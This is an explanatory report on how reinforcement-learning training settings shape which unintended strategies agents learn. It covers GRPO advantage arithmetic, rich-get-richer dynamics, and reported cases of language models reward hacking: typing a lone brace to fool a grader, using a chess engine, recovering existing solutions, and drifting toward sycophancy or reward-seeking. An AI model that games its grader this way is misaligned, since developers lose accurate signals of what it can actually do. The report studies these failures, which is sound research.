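# Whether training configuration changes which unintended strategies an AI agent learns

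## What is a training configuration, and what counts as an unintended strategy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have long used it for game-playing and robot control, and AI developers now use it to make language models better at mathematics and programming. Sometimes the program learns behaviour that its designers did not want. It may stop improving while its way of doing the task is still clumsy, or it may get a high score through a flaw in the scoring rule.

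An agent's unwanted behaviour may depend on its training configuration, or recipe, as well as on the task and the scoring rule. The configuration is the set of engineering choices behind a training run, such as the size of the network, the amount of experience used for each adjustment and the length of training. If these choices influence which unwanted behaviour an agent learns, the results of a safety test on one finished model may not apply to models trained with slightly different recipes.

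### How reinforcement learning works

The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is what it acts on, such as a game, a simulated road or a maths problem with a grader attached. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number) and a new state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions. This means the policy gives each action a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. In modern systems a neural network computes the probabilities, and training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. For a language model, the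 state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next fragment of text. The reward usually comes once, when a grader scores the whole answer.

A rollout is one attempt at a task, sampled from the current policy. Rollouts on the same prompt can differ, and training depends on this because it can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some rollout. After collecting enough rollouts, the training procedure makes an update, which is a small change to the weights that makes actions that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. It then collects new rollouts with the updated policy and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

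A training run involves random choices, including a new network's initial weights, the order of the data and every sampled action. The seed is the number that fixes these choices. Runs that differ only in their seed share a configuration but can still end differently, so comparing two configurations requires several runs of each. Mayor and colleagues ran every experiment with five seeds.

### The parts of a configuration

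A training configuration is everything engineers choose before a training run except the task and its reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of language models that learn to cheat at programming exercises, divides a training recipe into three components: the starting policy, the curriculum, and the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate). Its curriculum includes both the training prompts and their order. It is cleaner to count the prompts as part of the task and only their order as configuration, because new prompts can introduce new loopholes.

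The starting model is the network before reinforcement learning begins. A game-playing agent usually starts from random weights, whereas a language model has already picked up habits from training on a large amount of text. Network size is the number of weights, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves them. Data order is the sequence in which tasks or prompts appear.

Batch size is the amount of experience used for each update, and researchers count it in different units for different kinds of agent. Simulated agents often practise in parallel environments, which are copies of the task running at the same time. Their batch size is the number of copies times the number of steps collected from each. Mayor and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training method), and their default was 8 environments with 128 steps each, or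 1,024 steps. Running 128 environments for 8 steps each gives the same batch size, but the batch then contains short stretches of play from many environments instead of long stretches from a few.

For language models, batch size is the number of prompts per step times the number of answers per prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, a batch size of 512.

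Published batch sizes still need careful reading, because one batch can produce more than one change to the weights. PPO splits each batch into smaller slices and goes over it several times (four by default in the Atari experiments), so 1,024 steps of experience produce a number of small weight changes. Guo and colleagues collected 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 slices of 512. By the time training reached the last slice, the policy had already changed 15 times since it produced those answers.

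The step budget is the total amount of training allowed, and its unit determines what else changes when the batch size changes. Mayor and colleagues fixed theirs at 100 million environment steps, which allows about 98,000 batches of 1,024 steps, or about 6,100 batches 16 times as large. Enlarging the batch under such a budget therefore reduces the number of rounds of learning. Language-model researchers more often count updates, in which case a larger batch leaves the number of updates unchanged but increases the total experience.

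The table below compares two of these configurations with a third from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which trained a small language model against AI graders with known flaws.

| Setting | Mayor and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Atari games | maths, code and logic questions | maths questions |
| Starting model | untrained network | DeepSeek-V3 Base | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, briefly fine-tuned |
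| Method | PPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Batch size | 8 × 128 = 1,024 environment steps | 32 × 16 = 512 answers | 32 × 8 = 256 answers |
| Learning rate | software default | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| Step budget | 100 million environment steps | 10,400 updates | 300 updates |

Many other settings can affect behaviour. For instance, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length at update 8,200, both answer length and the model's performance jumped.

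### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Both language-model runs in the table use GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The procedure samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each answer against the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update promotes or suppresses that answer. For answer *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, it is the reward minus the group's mean reward *μ*, divided by the standard deviation *σ* of the group's rewards:

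$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If a grader gives each of eight answers in a group a reward of 1 or 0, and four receive a 1, those four each have an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. If only one receives a 1, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so that answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group contributes nothing to the update apart from an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

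The grader's scores are the only information about the answers that the formula uses, so a lone answer that tricked the grader gets the same +2.65 as a lone correct one.

The division is a design choice. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with variants including Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but skips the division. With Dr. GRPO, a lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875, and each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 0.5. The lone success therefore counts 1.75 times as much, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO.

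### Poor local optima and exploits

Designers can usually measure only something close to what they want. The true reward measures what they want, and the proxy reward is the score used in training. An unintended strategy is a learned behavior that the designers did not want. An agent can learn one in two quite different ways.

A local optimum is a strategy that no small change improves, although a better one exists. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching the goal of a maze might learn to circle until it bumps into the goal. The reward has no flaw to fix, since the agent does reach the goal, only late. The agent has failed to find the direct route, and no slight variation on circling does better.

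An exploit, or reward hack, earns high reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task. One of the graders that Lyu and colleagues examined was a language model meant to compare an answer with the correct solution. It accepted a single opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of 471 test problems. Before training, the policy solved only about 17% of the study's hard problems, so an agent facing this grader could earn far more reward by typing a brace than by attempting the mathematics. Exploits also occur without an AI grader. For example, simulated traffic agents keep the average speed high by leaving some cars waiting to merge.

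The two failures look different to an engineer watching the score during training. With a poor local optimum, the score levels off below what the task allows. An exploit can look like success because the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays flat or falls, so the engineer can detect it only by checking the true reward separately. The two failures can overlap, since an agent may get stuck on a mediocre exploit when a higher-scoring one exists.

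Researchers disagree about how much harm the term "reward hacking" implies. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, apply it to any behaviour that scores highly without solving the task as intended. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimizing the proxy must lower the true reward. The looser definition is better suited to studying training configuration because it includes cases where a model learns to cheat without losing true reward, such as by typing a brace on problems it could never solve.

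Calling a strategy "unintended" also assumes that the intention was clear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of its ability, and it used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it did not use an engine in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some apparent exploits are reasonable readings of a vague instruction.

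Reward hacking is rare in some of the newest models and common in others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* found cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged across 25 scenarios. Both models were released in November 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. Models also cheat more on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier model tested on unseen programming problems tried to recover an existing solution, mostly on the hardest problems. Wording affects the rate too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding a line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one task from 34% to 7%. None of these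 results isolates the effect of configuration, because the models differ in their training tasks and rewards as well as their recipes.

### Whether, when and which

"Does configuration matter?" combines three questions: whether the agent learns an unintended strategy at all, when it learns one, and which one it learns if several are available. A setting could easily change the answer to one of these without changing the others.

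Timing is the easiest to study. Researchers measure the onset, the training step at which an exploit becomes common, and each study sets its own threshold. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts cheat. When they started from the same policy and changed the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts or the learning rate, the onset moved substantially. Lyu and colleagues use a much lower threshold. They count an exploit once its share of test answers has risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks, ten updates apart. A run could meet that threshold long before half of its answers were exploits, so onset steps from the two studies are not comparable.

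Whether an exploit appears is harder to establish, because training runs are finite. Lyu and colleagues stopped at 300 updates, and a run that showed no exploit by then might have shown one by 600. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches their threshold. A setting that delays an exploit past the end of training therefore looks the same as one that prevents it, unless someone trains for longer. Similarly, an agent that looks stuck in a poor local optimum may only need more time.

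To study which strategy an agent learns, researchers need a task with several ways to earn reward. In Lyu and colleagues' task, graders accepted 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer at different rates. They define the propensity of each kind of answer as how often the model produces it before training, and its exposure as that propensity multiplied by the chance that the grader rewards it. If 2% of a model's answers are a lone brace and the grader accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 1.2%, or about three rewarded braces in each batch of 256 answers. Three of their runs used the same grader, with the same flaws, but different seeds and starting models. The loophole that took hold first was not the same in all three.

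Such changes can be phase transitions, in which the kind of behaviour changes suddenly as a setting such as network size gradually increases. Researchers who test on either side of a transition can reach opposite conclusions about the same task and reward.

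## How can the same reward lead to different strategies?

A strategy comes to dominate an agent's behavior during training only if the agent samples it, the grader rewards it, and its probability grows faster than that of the other strategies in use. The grader determines which strategies earn reward, but the training configuration affects which strategies the agent samples and how fast the probability of each rewarded strategy grows. Two runs with identical rewards can therefore produce different strategies.

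### Sampling comes first

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. The step budget therefore matters. Suppose a model produces some exploit once in 100,000 answers. Lyu and colleagues used 300 updates of 256 answers, or 76,800 answers in total, which gives about a 54% chance of the exploit appearing at least once. The run of Guo and colleagues used about 5.3 million answers, in which it would appear about 53 times. This calculation holds the exploit's probability constant, although in practice it drifts as training changes the model. Exposure depends both on how often the model produces the exploit and on how often the grader rewards it.

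The starting model matters at least as much, because it supplies the strategies. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and an artificial arithmetic that used symbols instead of numbers. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The model could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, and each method suited one kind of problem. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions, or a random mixture of the two.

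All three versions began with about 80% accuracy on short problems. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on longer problems, using the same reward for correct final answers. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The mixed model reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem in all three runs. The single-method models got stuck in a poor local optimum because they had no better method to sample. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a new method emerge during reinforcement learning.

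That last finding may not hold everywhere. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new higher-level strategies. They worked in an artificial environment where they knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. If reinforcement learning can also build exploits this way, searching the starting model's answers will miss some of them.

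### Common strategies grow faster

The simplest model of the competition between strategies treats the policy as a short list. Each strategy *i* has a logit *θ<sub>i</sub>*, an adjustable number that can take any value, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the strategy's reward, *r̄* the average reward under the current policy and *η* the learning rate, then following the gradient of expected reward gives this update:

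$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \Delta\theta_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

A strategy's logit rises if the strategy earns more reward than average. The rise is proportional to the strategy's current probability, because the agent samples common strategies more often.

Now suppose strategies A and B both earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. A starts with a probability of 20%, B with 10% and failure with the remaining 70%. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B each beat it by 0.7. A's logit rises by 0.14*η* and B's by only 0.07*η*. The ratio between them therefore grows, which makes A's advantage in the next update larger still. With *t* for training time, scaled so that the learning rate drops out, the general rule for two strategies with equal reward *r* is:

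$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (p_A - p_B)(r - \bar r)$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as A is more common than B and some worse strategy keeps the average below *r*. The research group Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that the ratio always increases in this setting. In the example, when failures have fallen to 1% of attempts, A has about 92.5% of the probability and B about 6.5%, even though both earn the same reward.

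The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a different answer. Under it, a strategy's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

so two equally rewarded strategies grow by the same percentage and their ratio never changes. A and B would finish at about 66% and 33%. The two rules look alike, but the softmax rule applies the factor *p<sub>i</sub>* to the logit, and a change in the logit then changes the probability in proportion to *p<sub>i</sub>* again. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how the parameters encode the probabilities, removes the extra factor and reproduces the replicator equation for a simple list of strategies.

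The rich-get-richer effect depends partly on how the policy stores its probabilities, and a language model does not store one logit per strategy. Geodesic lists other policy representations as an open question. The calculation still shows that strategies with equal reward can grow at different rates.

The extra factor also makes rare strategies slow to start. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a growth rate proportional to [*p*(1−*p*)]² for the probability *p* of using a strategy that works. With one working strategy and one failing one, a strategy that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, compared with 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation. An engineer who stops training early could therefore miss a rare exploit under the softmax rule that they might have caught under the replicator equation.

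The same derivation covers runs with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The final log-odds of using a working strategy equal the starting log-odds plus the reward divided by the penalty's strength, so the starting model's habits always have some effect on the result. With a reward of 1 and a strong penalty of 0.2, a strategy that starts at 1% ends at about 60%, and one that starts at 10% ends at about 94%. With a penalty of 0.05, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, both would end close to 100%.

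### When the exploit pays better

Exploits often earn more than honest work, so reward and starting probability can favor different strategies. Geodesic modelled an agent that could solve 80% of its tasks faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always earned 1. The agent learned the hack when both strategies started with equal probability, but it learned the faithful strategy first when the hack started out rare.

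Suppose the faithful strategy starts at 9%, the hack at 1% and failure at 90%. The average reward is 0.082. The faithful strategy's logit rises by 0.09 × 0.718 = 0.065 (times the learning rate) and the hack's by 0.01 × 0.918 = 0.009, so the faithful strategy's logit rises about seven times as fast despite its lower reward. Once failures have disappeared, no remaining strategy earns less than the faithful one. If the faithful strategy has 99% of the probability and the hack 1%, the average reward is 0.802. The faithful strategy's reward of 0.8 is now slightly below average, so the hack starts to gain on it.

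In this model, the highest-reward strategy always becomes the most likely one if training continues long enough. A lower-reward strategy that starts with a higher probability can still be ahead when training ends if the step budget is too small. The highest-reward strategy is guaranteed to overtake it eventually because the softmax rule keeps every probability above zero. In a real run, however, the agent may never try a strategy with a probability of one in a billion.

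### A rare exploit and the size of the group

GRPO works differently because it scores answers in groups. Suppose an exploit makes up 1% of a model's answers to a prompt and no other answer earns any reward. The chance that a group of *G* answers contains the exploit is 1 − 0.99<sup>*G*</sup>. If the exploit appears exactly once, its advantage is (*G* − 1)/√*G*. This formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 and is the default in much GRPO software, so a lone success in a group of eight gets 2.47 here rather than the 2.65 calculated earlier by dividing by *G*. The update then averages over the group, so one answer's influence is its advantage divided by *G*.

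| Group size | Chance the group contains the exploit | Advantage of a single success | Advantage divided by group size | Average push on the exploit's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 7.7% | 2.47 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 3.75 | 0.23 | 0.036 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 7.88 | 0.12 | 0.066 |

Larger groups include the exploit more often, but each instance gets less weight. The exploit's probability rises in occasional jumps with small groups and in frequent small steps with large ones.

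The last column averages over all groups, including those with no exploit and those with several. The two effects do not cancel: on average, a group of 64 pushes the exploit up 2.7 times as hard as a group of eight, even if the engineer uses fewer prompts to keep the total number of answers fixed. Dividing by the standard deviation causes most of the difference. Without that step, as in Dr. GRPO, the average push is 0.0087 for groups of eight and 0.0097 for groups of 64, so group size mainly affects the noise.

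The example depends heavily on nothing else earning reward. If the model already solves the prompt half the time, each exploit gets an advantage of only about 1, whatever the group size. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on prompts that the model cannot otherwise solve.

When two strategies earn the same reward, the more common one is still reinforced more on average, despite the division. Both get the same advantage within a group, but the more common one appears more often.

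### Batch size as sampling noise

The equations above describe the average path, which training would follow if it used every strategy's exact probability and reward. Real training estimates these from a batch of rollouts. If A and B each have a probability of 10%, their shares of a batch of eight rollouts will typically differ by about 16 percentage points. In a batch of 512, the typical gap is about 2 points. The strategy that happens to appear more often in the batch gets the larger update, and the rich-get-richer dynamic can make its lead last.

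Runs that differ only in their seed should therefore vary more in outcome when batches are small and stay close to the average path when batches are large. This is a prediction of the model, and only experiments can show whether it holds for real agents.

Geodesic's simulations agree with it, which is expected because they use the same equations. The runs started at a point exactly balanced between two equally rewarded strategies. With a small batch and a high learning rate, they ended far apart, many of them close to one strategy or the other. With a large batch and a low learning rate, they varied less. But the number of updates also differed between the two settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

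In the model, learning rate and batch size largely substitute for each other. Sampling noise in one update has a variance proportional to the learning rate squared divided by the batch size. Covering the same distance with a lower learning rate takes proportionally more updates, so the total variance depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Halving the learning rate should therefore reduce the scatter in outcomes about as much as doubling the batch size. Raising both by the same factor, a common engineering rule, might leave the scatter unchanged.

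Larger batches make the outcome more consistent, but not necessarily better. If the exploit is the more common of two equally rewarded strategies, the average path leads to the exploit, and nearly every large-batch run ends there. With small batches, a few runs would learn the other strategy by chance. Small batches can also lead runs to the exploit. In Geodesic's faithful-versus-hack model, the average path from some starting points led to the faithful strategy, at least for the length of training simulated, but some small-batch runs from those points sampled the hack early and learned it instead.

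### Traits that spread by association

So far we have treated each strategy as a single item with its own reward. Real behaviour has many features, and some become more common even though the grader never checks for them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

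Let *s* be a trait score for each answer, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not, and let *T* be its average. Let *ω* be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. Then the change in the average is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance, or selection term, is positive when the answers that gained probability have the trait more often than the rest. The other term, transmission, measures how the same answer's score changes between checkpoints, which can happen when researchers measure a trait from the network's internal activity. It is zero for a trait visible in the text, since a flattering answer remains flattering whichever checkpoint produced it.

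Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers have some trait, compared with 20% of the incorrect ones. Overall, 40% of answers have the trait. An update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each incorrect answer by 0.9. The trait's share rises to 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 20% = 42%, and this 2-point increase equals the covariance between the multiplier and the trait. If the trait were equally common among correct and incorrect answers, its share would not change.

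Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. They kept the reward the same and varied how strongly a trait correlated with good actions. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, even though the reward did not depend on the trait.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. To measure sycophancy, they gave the trained models questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer to match. After only 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

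The close match between the Price estimates and the measured changes is weaker evidence for hitchhiking than it may seem. The equation is an identity, true by algebra for any update, and calculating *ω* requires the probabilities from both before and after the update, so it accounts for a change that has already happened. The experiment itself is better evidence, because a different correlation produced a different trait under the same scoring rule. However, suggestions are part of the prompts, so Soubki and colleagues varied the task, not the training configuration.

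In the equation, configuration could still affect the correlation between a trait and success. This correlation may differ between starting models. A small batch can also produce a correlation by chance, if the few answers that succeeded happen to share an irrelevant feature. Averaging over more answers makes these chance correlations smaller.

Sometimes training performance doesn't reveal the trait that determines how an agent will generalise. Geodesic simulated an agent with three kinds of internal reasoning: ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The aligned and misaligned kinds performed equally well on the training task, but the misaligned kind behaved differently in new situations. Three runs that started with different mixtures had identical success curves, yet only the run that began with a larger share of aligned reasoning generalised well. According to Geodesic, Barzdukas and colleagues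 (2026) produced similar results in language models built to contain such mixtures. Nobody has shown how often ordinary training produces these mixtures.

### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could rig a set of software tests, conclude that a grader would catch it, and do the task properly. A simulated boat that learns to circle for points, however, has hacked its reward without any concept of reward.

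*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when training should favour this kind of reasoning. It sorts rollouts into two types. A fraction *p* of them reason about reward and earn an average of *a*, and the others rely on local skills, meaning habits suited to one environment, and earn *b*:

$$\text{expected reward} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

If *a* is larger than *b*, training increases *p*. But *b* also rises, because a model that rarely reasons about reward spends most of its training practising local skills. If *b* catches up with *a* while *p* is still small, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage and *p* stops increasing.

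Training on more environments can change whether an agent mainly learns to seek reward in general or learns local skills specific to each environment. This assumes that reward-seeking transfers, so that learning it in one environment makes it more likely in the others, while local skills transfer much less. Each new environment then strengthens reward-seeking in all of them but does little for the local skills used in the others. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed before it dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line when the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with up to 10,000 dissimilar environments gave the same qualitative pattern, provided that reward-seeking gave a skill advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

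The argument depends mostly on those conditions. The model does not account for any downside of longer reasoning, and it assumes that the two kinds of skill develop separately. If a reward-seeking model needs the same local skills to act on its conclusions, its head start could be much smaller. If ordinary good habits, such as careful arithmetic, transfer just as widely, more variety would help them too.

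Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) replaces this picture with a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework breaks the change in how often a trait appears into separate, measurable training pressures, and its developers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. It also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking, when total computation is fixed and each environment therefore gets a smaller share of the practice. This prediction concerns task variety, but the toy model depends on the starting probability of reward-seeking and the length of training, which are both part of the configuration.

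Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training and taught each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model, that did not find this effect. The two models differ in too many ways to explain why the results differed, and neither study varied the number of environments while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed.

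### Does one strategy always take over?

The rich-get-richer model implies that one strategy should eventually displace others that are equally good. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) derive a similar result for language models in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They treat two answers as the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both react in nearly the same way to updates on other answers. On a set of maths problems, groups defined this way matched recognisable solution methods.

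A theorem by Huang and colleagues covers GRPO and two relatives, DAPO and GSPO. With high probability, after a short initial period, training concentrates nearly all of the probability for a given prompt on one strategy, though the theorem does not determine which one. The result requires a learning rate that is very small compared with the limit on each policy change, and answers that are long but much shorter than one divided by the learning rate. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary training recipes meet these conditions.

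A penalty for drifting from the starting model does not reliably prevent this. Huang and colleagues prove that if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty, the optimal model still puts almost all its probability on that strategy. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly in two model families under five training recipes, two of which included such a penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative methods. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and balances how fast each one improves. It raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines. This gain supports their explanation, but Mesh Learning also changes the prompts, which could help for other reasons.

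The collapse theorem concerns the strategies for a single prompt, so a model can settle on one method per problem and still have several methods overall. In the arithmetic experiment of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the mixed model kept both of its methods and learned to use a different one for each kind of problem. When the researchers changed the proportion of forward-type problems to 75% or 90%, the share of forward solutions changed to match. A model could similarly learn to work honestly on problems it can solve and cheat on the others.

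Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that their results held under various changes to the training settings. The softmax rule suggests this is because both methods started out equally likely and the better one for each problem earned much more reward, so the outcome depended mostly on that difference and little on chance. Configuration should matter most when several strategies earn similar rewards or when the best one starts out rare.

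Strategies that earn the same reward for a correct answer may still earn different average rewards. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compares derivation, which rules out many possible answers at each step, with enumeration, which tries candidates one at a time. A grader that checks only the final answer gives both the same reward when they succeed. But derivation makes more progress per word, so it succeeds more often on harder problems. Adding suitable tasks to the training mixture encouraged the model to use derivation. A strategy's average reward therefore depends on how hard the problems are, and it changes as the model gets better at each method.

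This is hard to fit into a model with a fixed list of strategies and fixed rewards. Giving each strategy its own logit is a further simplification, because a real network uses the same weights for many behaviours. Huang and colleagues found that answers using the same solution method strongly reinforced each other, while answers using different methods had weak or negative effects on each other. A rare exploit that resembles a common, well-rewarded behaviour could therefore become more likely before the agent ever samples it, and one that conflicts with such behaviour could become less likely even though the grader would reward it.

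## How much do runs differ when only the random seed changes?

Before crediting a training setting with an effect, researchers need to know how much runs differ when only the random seed changes. If an agent trained with a large batch learns to cheat and one trained with a small batch does not, batch size may be the cause, but two agents trained with the same batch size might have differed just as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning recipes, compares measuring this variation to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

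A language model starts from existing weights, so the seed mainly affects the order of the data, the initial values of any newly added weights and the sampled answers. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which trained small agents with PPO, warns that widely used software can produce different results even from the same seed.

### The spread in scores

Reinforcement-learning researchers have known for almost a decade that runs can differ widely when only the seed changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, using the same settings and ten different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like results from different methods, even though only the seeds differed. A standard statistical test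 gave *p* = 0.0016, which means that a gap this large should arise by chance about once in 600 comparisons. The test may have overstated the significance of the gap, because it used the whole of each learning curve and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Still, some papers of the time averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best few.

The same researchers also varied network size, with five runs per setting. A simple way to compare two settings is to divide the difference between their average scores, *m*, by the combined uncertainty in those averages:

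$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

Here *s* is the standard error, the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs per setting, luck can easily produce a *z* of 2 or less. Henderson and colleagues trained the runner with PPO using two sizes of policy network. The network with two layers of 64 units scored 2,201 on average (standard error 323), and the one with layers of 400 and 300 units scored −1,180 (standard error 444), so *z* is about 6. With TRPO the averages were 1,939 and 1,791, and *z* is about 0.6, so those runs show no detectable effect of network size.

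A large *z* shows that the change mattered, but not which part of it. With PPO, each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much as the smaller one's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. So the larger network might have done better with a lower learning rate.

Fine-tuned language models also vary between runs, though the amount differs widely between studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used a benchmark of 1,000 questions, where the choice of questions alone gives an uncertainty of about ±3.4 percentage points. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Published error bars often include only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so they can make a difference between two training recipes look far more reliable than it is.

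Safety scores also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on each dataset and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The largest gap was in a Llama model with about a billion weights, which scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Besides training, random sampling of the answers probably contributed to this gap. If a new training recipe raised this model's score by 0.05, one run each of the old and new recipes would not be enough to show that the new recipe caused the increase.

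One of the smaller differences appears in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), which repeated the last stage of training with three seeds and got accuracies between 67.2% and 69.2% on trivia questions. All three runs began from the same partly trained model, so these figures leave out any variation from earlier stages, which can matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which repeated pretraining runs were broadly stable, but with identifiable outliers.

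### Equal scores, different behaviour

Scores may differ across seeds only because some runs learned the same strategy better than others. Different seeds can also lead to different kinds of behaviour, even in runs that earn the same score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the standard test. The test examples resemble the training examples, so nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over another. Which one the engineer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed.

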